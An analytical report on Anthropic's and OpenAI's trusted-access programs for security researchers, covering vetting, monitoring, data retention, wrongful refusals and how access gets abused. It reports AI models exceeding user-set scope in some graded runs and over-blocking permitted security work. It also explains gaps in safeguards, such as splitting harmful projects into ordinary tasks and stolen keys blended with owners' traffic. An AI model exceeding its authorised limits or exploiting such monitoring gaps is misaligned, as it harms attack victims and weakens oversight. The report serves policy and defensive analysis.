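The firm also attests to security measures such as background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic wants links that its reviewers can check independently, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. The firm can't edit the application after submitting it, so it should reread it first.

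Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. If the firm already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits. Once Anthropic approves Red Team Access, an administrator creates a separate workspace, adds the testers and turns the tier on.

The firm still can't use this access for its clients. By default, approval covers only an organization's own systems and independent bug hunting, and nearly all of a testing firm's work is for clients. To test for them, the firm must register its testing as a "managed service", name a company officer who takes responsibility, and wait about another week for a second approval. Clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, which suits a normal test report. If the firm starts a client's test before the second approval, it breaks the program's terms and could lose its access.

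The whole process takes about three weeks if Anthropic meets its targets. The firm might save some time by registering the service as soon as it has Defense Access, but Anthropic doesn't make clear whether that approval would carry over to offensive work.

These documents show that the firm is real and has been hired before, but not that its next client owns the server the firm wants to attack. Anthropic asks companies' in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it doesn't list this confirmation among the documents for testing firms. A copy of each contract would be better evidence, although clients might object and reviewers would have much more to read.

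OpenAI's Daybreak Red covers authorized penetration testing, but the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", so the same firm would presumably have to join OpenAI's separate partner program. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that an approved partner can use the models in client engagements, but the client gets no access to them.

### Fewer blocks, more monitoring

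A block stops a request before the user gets anything, while monitoring lets the company find out what happened and act afterwards. Trusted access relaxes the blocks for approved users, so the company depends much more on monitoring to notice if one of them turns out to be an attacker. It therefore has good reason to monitor approved users more closely than others.

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its program by default, and people review the flags its software raises. Most customers can't use the program through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because Bedrock doesn't yet support that human review.

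OpenAI has added monitoring as its models have become more permissive. International Business Times reports that GPT-6 Cyber has monitoring designed for cyber tasks and checks on whether the model's behavior matches the user's authorization. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behavior.

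OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits that its user sets. Without special safety instructions, the model exceeded those limits in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, according to International Business Times. This training helps prevent an agent from accessing the wrong server by mistake, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest user who includes somebody else's server in the limits.

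Some customers want less monitoring through zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers after handling them. A security team may want this because its conversations contain passwords, clients' code and details of unfixed flaws. Anthropic allows it in the program only for organizations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models, and only for work on their own systems.

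The loss of oversight is considerable. Suppose an employee of an exempt company asks 30 questions over two months, each harmless by itself, that together amount to a plan for breaking into a rival. Software could still check each question as it arrived, but nobody could later read the 30 questions together. If the rival reported a break-in, Anthropic couldn't check what Claude had contributed. An employee whom the software wrongly flagged would also be worse off, because a reviewer would have no conversation to read on appeal.

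Humans apparently don't review the exempt customers' flags either, since Anthropic admits these customers on Bedrock even though the review function is missing there. Anthropic presumably knows them better than most customers, which makes misuse less likely. But an employee at one of these companies could still misuse the model, and the exemption would hide that person's activity along with everyone else's.

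Anthropic plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organizations will store the data in cloud systems they control. The data would then be preserved for an investigation. The arrangement is weaker if the organization's own managers are the suspects, because they would control the evidence.

Daybreak approval doesn't include zero retention, which users must request from OpenAI separately. Projects that use zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber generally also need Private Safety Processing. The onboarding guide doesn't explain how much OpenAI could see under this arrangement, so it is hard to compare with Anthropic's.

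Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told members that from 29 November it would train on Blue sessions from personal accounts, even if the user had switched training off. OpenAI said it wanted to improve its safeguards against cyber misuse. Business customers were exempt. After protests, OpenAI promised a way to opt out, and CyberScoop later reported that customers could keep opting out.

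The plan mattered because a session may contain a client's code or a software flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed. Infobae found no explanation of whether OpenAI would filter out unfixed flaws or let staff read the sessions. Independent researchers would have given up more privacy than company employees did, even though the companies could get the more powerful tier.

### What exists for biologists

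Joining either company's cyber program does not relax the blocks on a biologist's work. Anthropic states that its program adjusts only cyber safeguards and that safeguards for other fields, including research biology, stay on in every tier.

This separation makes sense because a certificate in penetration testing is good evidence that someone asking for an exploit is a tester, but no evidence of why the same person wants to modify a virus. If one approval covered both fields, a thief who stole a tester's account would also get help with biology. Monitoring is also a worse substitute for blocking in biology, because nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread, whereas after a cyberattack the company can warn the victim and the software maker can fix the flaw.

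The main biology exemptions predate the cyber programs. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a Life Science Research Special Access Program for vetted customers in fields such as biodefense. Approved customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI would still block help with making weapons. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed reduced safeguards for trusted users if other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and logging, gave equivalent assurance.

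Both documents follow the same logic as the cyber programs, but neither sets out tiers, required paperwork or review times. A virologist reading them can't tell whether a university post would be enough, or how long an answer would take. BioTIER has 149 questions that models should answer only for verified scientists, which shows how much ordinary research depends on such an exemption.

A person's employer is also weaker evidence of legitimate use in biology than in security, where a job at an established testing firm makes an attack unlikely. Biopreparat showed that a job at an established institute doesn't rule out weapons work. A company would do better to verify the project as well as the person, for instance by asking the institution's safety committee which organism and experiments it has approved. The committee could be wrong or complicit, but its answer would give reviewers something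 specific to compare with the researcher's requests.

### The case for letting defenders go first

Both companies justify these programs by arguing that attackers will eventually get powerful hacking tools, because other developers will release similar models, including open-weight ones that anyone can run without safeguards. Defenders who get the tools first can find and fix flaws before attackers look for them. Anthropic says Project Glasswing gave defenders this head start, and OpenAI warned in August that defenders' time to prepare was running out.

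The value of a head start depends on how often both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 unknown flaws (again, the numbers are invented) and defenders fix 300 before attackers get a comparable model. The attackers then find 100 of the original 1,000. If both sides find flaws at random, about 30 of those 100 are already fixed. If both sides' models tend to find the easiest flaws first, the number could be 80 or more. Head starts are therefore most valuable when attackers later use similar models, which the companies expect.

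Fixing a flaw in the code doesn't protect users until they install the update. If half of them haven't, the attackers can still use all 100 flaws against that half. They can also study an update to learn which flaw it repairs. The argument for defender-first access is therefore much stronger for a web service whose owner can update it overnight than for a hospital device that stays in use for 15 years.

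Finding flaws faster also creates more work for the people who have to fix them. Fernholz reports that defenders can feel they lack the resources to handle all the work AI companies have unleashed. In response, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for organizations that protect essential services. Credits help a volunteer write a fix, but somebody still has to review it and persuade users to install it.

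Critics disagree about whether the programs are too strict or too loose. Some researchers told TechCrunch that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who run open-weight models with the safeguards removed. That objection is weaker the further those models lag behind OpenAI's. Justicz's account of joining with a driver's license suggests that an attacker could have joined just as easily. Both criticisms can be right, because a check that requires little evidence of someone's profession lets some attackers in, and the company may then limit what every member can do.

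### What defenders have gained so far

OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per month. Both figures show demand, but they don't measure how much safer anyone became.

The better evidence comes from cases where someone outside OpenAI confirmed the result. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. Router owners benefited, but the models deserve only part of the credit because the researchers directed the work and tested the flaws on real systems.

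ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, reviewed 27 software projects with several AI models, some of them accessed through Daybreak. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the reported issues and confirmed 95% as genuine. This high accuracy matters because false reports waste maintainers' time. However, the figure covers only the issues that maintainers assessed, combines results from different companies' models, and doesn't measure how serious the flaws were.

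Justicz's discovery is a smaller example from outside government. He used GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue to search code in which he had once found a flaw, asking for others at least as bad. Two hours later, the model reported one that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, fixed it. Justicz says he spent about $5,000 in total to find several exploits, so the cost may be a bigger obstacle than the identity check for some hobbyists.

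OpenAI's own results are larger and harder to check. The company says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity. It says the model also helped write exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. International Business Times reports that independent verification is still limited. OpenAI's staff did this work, so it shows what the model can do when experts use it but reveals little about what Daybreak's members achieve.

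Customer testimonials are even weaker evidence. In OpenAI's announcement, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security firm, says GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. He may be right, but OpenAI chose the quotation and would be unlikely to quote a customer who saw no improvement.

None of these cases shows how much the exemption contributed. OpenAI lets unverified users review code for flaws, so users with standard access might have found some of the same ones. To measure the difference, a company could have similar teams review the same software, some with standard access to the model and others with relaxed access, and count the confirmed flaws that each team got fixed.

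OpenAI's own tests come closest to such a comparison, though they use models instead of teams. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse at finding flaws in a body of code and reporting them well. OpenAI thinks it did worse there because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. A defender whose main job is to find flaws and get them fixed might therefore gain little from the model with the fewest refusals.

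## Correcting wrongful refusal or loss of trusted access

Relaxed blocks help security testers only if the company recognizes them as testers. It may wrongly turn down a qualified applicant, keep blocking someone it has approved, or withdraw access it had given. These mistakes usually do less harm than a wrongful ban, because the person keeps an ordinary account. But once a company can tell verified users from others, it has a reason to tighten the blocks on ordinary accounts.

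### When a qualified person fails the check

In July 2026 a security researcher complained in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that they couldn't get into OpenAI's program. Anthropic had approved them immediately. Persona, the identity-checking company, accepted the researcher's document, but OpenAI's page then said their identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible". The researcher tried four or five times with the same result. A teammate hit the same error and got past it by trying different devices.

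The colleague's success suggests a software fault rather than a judgement about the team's work. The researcher guessed that mistakenly filing an organization's application had caused the problem. OpenAI's support staff replied that they couldn't override or explain the result, and that verification didn't support retries or appeals, although the page had displayed an instruction to retry. They later moved the case to a private ticket, so the outcome is unknown.

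Anthropic warns approved users that they may still be blocked from permitted work while it refines its safeguards. Other blocks result from the limits of the approval itself. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email that a recipient posted, covers only the listed accounts and the uses described in the application, so a tester who switches from the team's account to a personal one faces the standard blocks again.

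A whole team can also lose access because of a small administrative mistake. Anthropic's Red Team tier allows 75 users, including administrators. A company with 73 testers and two administrators is at the limit, and if it adds one more tester, all its workspaces lose Red Team access until it removes someone.

OpenAI withdraws an individual's approval if the person turns off its stricter login protection or no longer has a suitable hardware key registered. OpenAI says the person must then verify their identity again and is not guaranteed to regain access. Approval also requires a paid plan. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reports losing access on 7 July only because their plan no longer qualified, then failing verification several times after subscribing again. The login rules protect the account, but a lapsed subscription does not indicate whether someone works in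 security, so repeating the whole check afterwards creates another chance for a wrongful refusal.

### The August 2026 loss of Daybreak Blue

On 19 August, individual members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defensive work, reported that they had lost access. One of them wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had passed verification on 11 August and had used the tier without trouble since. The verification page now prompted members to start verification as if they had never applied. Several said they had received no notice.

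OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would have to verify again. It promised to prevent a repeat and emailed them a link. For some people, the link led to an error. Others completed the check and were told they were ineligible. Two reported that the page stopped accepting attempts after the third failure.

*Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) describes a member who lost access after more than a month in the program. Support confirmed that a technical fault had caused the loss and advised reapplying, but the new application failed. The member explained that they only wanted their earlier approval back. By the member's account, support answered that it couldn't reset the verification, restore the earlier result or change the new one, which it called a "definitive eligibility result".

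On its help page, as it stood on 20 August, OpenAI wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. It called this its own error and apologized. The forum reply differs slightly, because it reads as though the fault removed people's access, whereas the help page describes OpenAI removing it while fixing the fault.

One explanation that fits both is that the fault let in people who didn't meet the rules and the repair removed them, which would explain why some failed the second time. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If it is true, OpenAI should have told these members plainly that they had never qualified. Otherwise, OpenAI made qualified people prove themselves again because of its own mistake, then rejected some of them.

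On the same page, OpenAI ruled out retries and appeals for Daybreak verification, so people it sent back through the process could not contest the result. In late November, it was still telling affected members to reapply under its current requirements, without guaranteeing approval. Neither the forum reply nor the help page gives the number of people who lost or regained access.

Reporters found five affected researchers, all of them outside the United States and Europe. How surprising that is depends on where the members live. If 30% lived outside those regions and the fault affected members at random, all five would come from outside them about once in 400 times. If 80% did, it would happen about once in three. OpenAI doesn't publish the share. Reporters also don't find people at random. One person who complains may put them in touch with friends in the same country.

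Another clue is that the help page didn't mention regions in August, but by November OpenAI had added that Daybreak isn't available in every region and that it can't approve accounts for which the program is unavailable. A fault that ignored such a limit would produce roughly the pattern the press found. But OpenAI may have added the passage for an unrelated reason, and the people in the forum threads don't mention their countries. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the number of affected accounts and the number of members in each country.

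### Why another attempt is not an appeal

In July Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered a form for reports and appeals. Its current guide to the program doesn't mention the form and advises refused applicants to reapply after seven days. The form may still work for anyone who kept the link.

| Problem | Anthropic, December 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
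|---|---|---|
| Failed identity check | Several attempts, then a help form | Another attempt if the page offers one; support for technical faults |
| Refused application | Reapply after seven days | Support can't override or explain the decision |
| Approved but still blocked | Check the account, workspace and tier | Check the settings, then send support the details of the request |
| Access withdrawn | No separate appeal described | Follow the notice; reapply where OpenAI allows it |

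OpenAI's wording is less strict than it was in August, when it ruled out retries altogether. But neither company currently describes a way to have a different reviewer reconsider a refused application. Banned users have more recourse, because both companies let them file an appeal.

A second attempt fixes only some mistakes. Suppose verification wrongly fails 10% of qualified applicants. If blurry photos cause all the failures and a new photo is just as likely to be blurry, one retry cuts the rate to 1%. If the failures instead happen because the software can't read one country's identity cards, the rate stays at 10% after a retry, and all the refused applicants come from that country. They need a person who can look at the card and accept it.

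If ordinary support staff could overrule a refusal, an attacker with a convincing story could contact one agent after another until somebody gave in. A small specialist team could hear appeals instead, with access to the original evidence and a record of earlier attempts. As with bans, the company can keep the details of its fraud checks secret and still tell people that their country isn't covered or that their document has expired.

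For a fault like the one in August, the company could look up each member's earlier approval before asking them for anything. If the approval was sound, the company could restore it, perhaps with a deadline for verifying again. Only people whose first check had a real gap would need to start over.

### People the rules leave out

Some qualified people will fail verification even if the company makes no mistakes. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original, physical photo ID and doesn't allow photocopies, digital IDs or temporary paper IDs. This makes it harder to use a stolen scan, but it also excludes refugees who have only temporary papers. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, so a talented 17-year-old bug hunter has to wait. Both companies use Persona, so someone whose document Persona can't read may fail at both.

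Researchers who need anonymity face a harder choice. Someone investigating their own government's spyware may be safe only while nobody can connect the work to their name. Persona stores the ID and selfie, and Anthropic says it doesn't copy the images or train its models on them. But Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, and it may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand.

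A pseudonym with ten years of published bug reports is good evidence of skill, but it doesn't let the company recognize a banned person who returns under another name. A university or a digital rights group could perhaps hold the real name and vouch for the researcher, although it would then face the same legal demands.

Independent researchers can't apply for either company's penetration-testing tier. OpenAI says some individuals have Daybreak Red as an exception, but there is no way to request one. The exclusion matters because Blue barely reduced refusals of advanced offensive work in OpenAI's own test. Individuals may be excluded because they can't easily meet security requirements like those Anthropic sets for Red Team organizations. For example, a person working alone can't credibly run a background check on themselves. A company could instead let individuals work on a locked-down remote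 machine that it controls.

Access can also depend on where a researcher bought the model. In *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user of Cursor, a coding tool that resells Claude, asked how to join Anthropic's program and was told that only enterprise teams could.

A new testing firm without an accreditation needs recent client work to get the tools that its established competitors already use to win clients. Anthropic also asks for two certified testers, which a one-person business can't supply. Finding a new security flaw is probably the best way around these requirements, because a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name replaces the other documents.

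In October Anthropic's listed reasons for refusing organizations included the kind of work, difficulty confirming the applicant's identity, and the risk that someone could divert the access or a government could compel it. Anthropic was also more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. These risks are real even when the applicant is honest. But a firm can't change its country's laws in seven days, so advising it to reapply doesn't help. Anthropic's guide no longer includes the list, which makes it harder for a refused firm to tell whether better evidence would help.

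### Measures that widen access

OpenAI's billion-dollar subsidy is partly for defenders who want Daybreak but can't afford it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*). In *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, OpenAI invites critical infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to ask for help, but says that asking guarantees neither money nor access to a model. Credits solve a small hospital's lack of budget but don't help a researcher whose identity card fails the check.

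In September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to defend civilian infrastructure. Ukraine clearly needs the help, since its incident response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. But the offer covers only teams that the government chooses, so an independent researcher in Kyiv still has to apply individually.

The most useful measure might be to reduce the number of people who need approval. When OpenAI launched the program, it said its goal was for very few users to have to join. If the standard model handles a kind of defensive work without blocking it, nobody needs a passport, a hardware key or an accreditation to do that work.

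### Deciding which security firms can compete

A security firm that is refused access can also lose business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued in June 2026 that competitive advantage in the industry, which used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, now also comes from access to models. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had just expanded to more than 200 companies and governments. Axios also pointed to a commercial motive for selective access, which lets the AI companies sell their most dangerous capabilities while they consider going public.

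In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026), OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". But the new model went first to vetted vendors, organizations and researchers, with wider access to follow. A vendor that gets a better model three months before its rivals can sign customers in the meantime, even if OpenAI never meant to favor it.

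The choice has since extended to what vendors can sell. OpenAI vets the security companies in its partner program, whose launch Axios covered in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt Claude. Anthropic has a sound safety reason, because nobody has vetted those customers, but its rule still limits which products a security firm can build.

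The conflict of interest is worse when the AI company also sells security products. OpenAI now offers a Daybreak plugin that continuously scans code, investigates findings and prepares fixes, so a firm that sells a code scanner may need a competitor's approval for trusted access. OpenAI says a contract or purchase can't guarantee access, which is some protection against vendors buying it. But OpenAI also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a test vague enough that it could favor large, well-known firms even if no one intends it to.

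There is some evidence that one company's refusal doesn't shut a person out of the profession. AppSec Santa (2026) described Anthropic's program in its early weeks as open to independent researchers and small firms, and named Lyrie.ai, IRONSCALES and MIND among the first members. The researcher whom OpenAI turned down in July could still use Claude. Researchers have fewer alternatives when they need the strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced cyber features.

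Firms evidently think admission helps them sell. Cycode announced its place in Anthropic's program, and *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, published on the firm's website, describes the vetting as "an independent read on how we operate, not a marketing badge". Neither announcement is evidence that an excluded competitor lost a customer. Finding out would require comparing the contracts won by similar firms with and without access. In the meantime, an AI company could keep its sales and product staff out of admission decisions and let an outside body hear appeals from its competitors.

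### Figures a program could publish

A program could publish the following every six months without revealing how it detects fraud:

- **Refusals by region and applicant type.** Separate figures for individuals, small firms, large firms and governments, split into failed identity checks, ineligible applicants and insufficient evidence.
- **Time to a decision.** The median for each tier, plus the time by which nine in ten applicants had an answer. Applications still waiting need to count too, or the slowest cases will be missing.
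- **Reversals.** The number of refused applicants who later got in, and whether they did so by reapplying, through support or on appeal.
- **Lost access.** The number of members removed for misuse, for a lapsed requirement and through the company's own faults, with the share restored in each group.

A program can't tell from refusal rates alone how many qualified applicants it turns away. If it refused 10% of applicants in one region and 30% in another, the second region might have more forgers, or its honest applicants might have documents that the software can't read. Reviewers could check 200 random refusals from each region by hand, asking for further evidence if needed. If they found that 10 of the 200 applicants in the first region and 80 of the 200 in the second were qualified, wrongful refusals would affect about 0.5% of all applicants in the first region and 12% in the second, a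 24-fold difference compared with the threefold difference in refusal rates.

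## Preventing abuse of trusted access

Any program that admits thousands of qualified people will probably admit a few who abuse it. Someone can lie about being a professional, or a real professional can turn to crime. A thief can take over an honest member's account, and a member can give someone else access. A member's work can also drift from what the company approved.

There seems to be no public, confirmed case of an approved member of OpenAI's or Anthropic's program using the relaxed blocks for an attack, but this is only mildly reassuring because both programs are less than a year old. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This doesn't rule out abuse by a verified member, because its verification program covered Opus and Sonnet models at the time, and attackers did use models from those families. Most evidence on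 how exemptions fail comes from elsewhere, including other professions and thefts of ordinary accounts.

### False credentials

The US trucking regulator runs a database of commercial drivers who have broken drug or alcohol rules. For years, it let anyone register as a substance abuse professional by ticking boxes, without checking that they were one. FreightWaves' *FMCSA moves to close the door on Clearinghouse fraud* reports that a truck driver with none of the required credentials registered this way and charged other drivers $100 to $350 each to clear their records. By his own estimate, he cleared more than 600.

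In April 2026 the regulator began checking the identity of new registrants. An identity check would have shown who the truck driver was, but not that he had no clinical training. AI companies face the same problem when they ask individuals for a photo ID and a description of their work. The regulator also postponed checks on existing users, so the change did not at first affect people who had already registered falsely.

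An impostor can also gain trusted access by being hired. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people who used invented personas to apply for remote technology jobs, with tools that could help them pass identity checks over live video. If a security firm hires such a person, its administrator may give them trusted access along with everyone else. Anthropic limits this risk in its two higher tiers by letting administrators add only people on the team named in the application, but Anthropic still relies on the employer to know who those people are.

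A real record of achievement doesn't prove that someone is honest. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into. If the claim is true, this person could show a reviewer genuine proof of payment for finding flaws.

### Professionals who turn to crime

Ryan Goldberg worked for the incident response firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin worked for DigitalMint, negotiating with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims, according to The Record's *Ransomware responders plead guilty to using ALPHV in attacks on US organizations*. In 2023 they and a third man, Angelo Martino, used the ALPHV BlackCat ransomware to attack companies.

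The three men agreed to give ALPHV BlackCat's operators 20% of any ransom payment, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. One victim paid about $1.2 million, leaving each man roughly $320,000. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025 and later received four years each in prison.

Martino, who also worked for DigitalMint, betrayed its clients as well. He sold five victims' confidential negotiating positions to BlackCat attackers, according to the Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. CyberScoop reports that a total of $75.3 million was extorted from those five companies. Martino was sentenced to 70 months in prison in July 2026.

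The crimes involved no AI program and took place before either company had one. But all three men would have looked like good applicants, with established employers, relevant experience and an obvious professional reason to ask about ransomware. A criminal record check in 2024 would probably have missed these crimes, because the guilty pleas came about two years after the attacks. Country restrictions wouldn't have helped either, since the men lived in Georgia, Texas and Florida. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, reports that OpenAI was tightening such restrictions in 2026.

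This case shows that vetting can correctly confirm an applicant's profession and still admit a criminal, though we can't tell from one case how common such people are.

### Stolen accounts

Attackers already steal access to AI models. Anthropic describes criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters who took API keys, the long passwords that let software call a model, from their victims' systems. The criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Another attacker, a French-speaking activist, ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. There is no sign that any of these keys carried trusted access, but someone who stole a verified tester's key would get a model that refuses much less.

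A stolen key also makes the attack look like the work of its owner. The French-speaking activist deliberately mixed the malicious traffic with that of the keys' owners. A theft can therefore easily lead to wrongful enforcement, especially against a penetration tester, whose ordinary work resembles an attack. When a trusted account suddenly behaves differently, the company could suspend the exemption, contact the owner through a separate channel and wait to ban anyone until it knows who sent the requests.

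### Access through a contractor

A small group in a private online chat got access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, says the group used the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) says the group also relied on information from an earlier leak at another company.

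Bloomberg's source said the group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cyberattacks. The source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor, The Next Web reported. The company doesn't seem to have published its findings.

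The contractor was a supplier to Anthropic, not one of the organizations the company had chosen to receive the model, so limiting the number of users at each of those organizations would not have prevented the breach. A company that restricts access to a model has to apply the same rules to its evaluators and other suppliers.

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen". About 40 companies had been given the model, which he thought meant thousands of people could use it. He also concluded, without offering evidence, that China must already have it.

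His point about numbers is easy to check with a simple model. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose *q*, the chance that any given user's access leaks, is 1 in 5,000. With 25 users, the chance of at least one leak is 0.5%. With 500 it is about 10%, and with 5,000 it is 63%. So a company can reasonably assume access won't leak when it gives a model to 25 people, but with 5,000 it should plan for a leak.

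### Work that drifts

Access can also be misused without anyone lying to get it or stealing it. Suppose a bank's testers are approved to use a model to attack the bank's own systems. A year later, one of them moves to the team that examines companies the bank might buy, and uses the model on one of those companies' servers. The tester's identity and employer haven't changed, but the permission doesn't cover this target.

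Organizations often fail to remove access when someone's job changes. An audit of US Customs and Border Protection, described in ExecutiveGov's *DHS OIG Finds CBP IT Access Control Deficiencies*, found that 17% of employees who had transferred within the agency still had access they no longer needed. The agency had also failed to promptly disable 20% of the sampled accounts of people who had left. If a large security agency makes this mistake so often, a testing firm that manages its own list of approved users could too.

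Legitimate research can also be the first stage of an attack. One group in Anthropic's report tested copies of security products for flaws in its own lab, as many honest researchers do. In separate sessions, it tried to exploit the same kinds of products at government organizations. A reviewer who saw only the lab work might well have approved it. To notice the connection, a monitor has to compare sessions over weeks and check the targets against the purpose stated in the application.

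### Where to spend money first

How much a company should spend on vetting, login security and monitoring depends on which failures are most common. Nobody has published those rates, so this example uses invented numbers. A program has 10,000 approved users. After vetting, five of them (1 in 2,000) still have bad intentions. Thieves take over another ten accounts (1 in 1,000) in a year, which brings the total to 15 abused accounts.

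In a program with 10 stolen accounts and five dishonest members, login protection that stops 90% of thefts would reduce the number of abused accounts from 15 to six. The share held by dishonest members would rise from a third to five-sixths.

Suppose the company can buy any of three measures for $500,000. Better login protection stops 90% of the remaining thefts, stricter vetting keeps out half of the dishonest members, and better monitoring stops half of all abuse before it does damage. The table shows how many abused accounts each would prevent.

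| Measure | If bought first | If bought after login protection |
|---|---|---|
| Login protection (or a further improvement to it) | 9 | 0.9 |
| Stricter vetting | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Better monitoring | 7.5 | 3 |

Login protection is clearly the best first purchase. Monitoring is the best second one because it works against both account thieves and dishonest members. More login protection would be the worst second purchase, since it could prevent at most one more stolen account.

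The other two measures also harm honest people more than the table suggests. If the stricter vetting turned away 2% of honest applicants, the company would refuse about 200 of them to keep out two or three abusers. If the monitoring wrongly flagged 1% of honest members, it would flag about 100 of them along with three abusers, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct. A flag would therefore justify a quick human review but not a withdrawal of access.

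The ranking could change with different assumptions. If only 1 in 20,000 members had bad intentions, stolen accounts would still make up two-thirds of the abused accounts after login protection. Counting accounts also leaves out how long each abuse lasts. A thief may lose access within a week, while a careful, dishonest member could go unnoticed for years. A company can replace these guesses by recording the cause of every confirmed abuse and how long it took to find.

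### What each control can't stop

OpenAI and Anthropic have both added controls that match particular failures.

| Control | What it mainly prevents | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-backed passkeys (OpenAI, individuals) | Theft of a login through a fake website | A dishonest owner, or malware on the owner's computer |
| Short-lived keys (Anthropic) | Long use of a leaked key | A thief who acts within hours |
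| Limits of 75 or 25 users (Anthropic) | Access spreading through a large company | Abuse by someone on the approved team |
| Organization-controlled devices (Anthropic) | Use from infected or personal computers | An employee who abuses an approved device |
| Background checks (Anthropic) | Hiring people with known criminal records | Someone who hasn't been caught |
| Separate approval to serve customers (Anthropic) | Open resale of the model | Secret resale |
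| Permanent prohibitions (both) | Openly harmful requests | Harmful projects split into ordinary tasks |
| Withdrawal of access (both) | Further abuse from the same account | Use of what the person already has |

A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key. OpenAI requires individual members to keep theirs on a physical device that prevents copying, such as a small USB key. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives a start date of 1 September 2026, but OpenAI now lists 1 October as the deadline for existing members.

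The passkey is part of a setting that also turns off passwords and account recovery by email or text message, and shortens the time a user stays logged in, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). These changes make the passkey harder to bypass, but they also make it harder for honest members to regain access. Recovery takes at least 48 hours even with a valid recovery key, and a member who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

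A passkey protects the login, so it does little against malware that takes over a session the owner has already opened. Anthropic describes criminals whose malware kept sending them new sessions from a victim's computer as the old ones stopped working. Shorter sessions make this theft less convenient for the criminals but don't stop it.

Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. A key stolen at a random moment would work for three and a half days on average, compared with three weeks in the ShinyHunters case. But even a day is long enough to do serious damage. In another intrusion, the same attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

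From 15 December 2026, Anthropic's Defense tier no longer allows long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends that a customer's software prove its identity each time and receive a temporary credential. OpenAI also accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list. A thief who copies a key then has to use it from inside the member's network, which is harder than using it from elsewhere.

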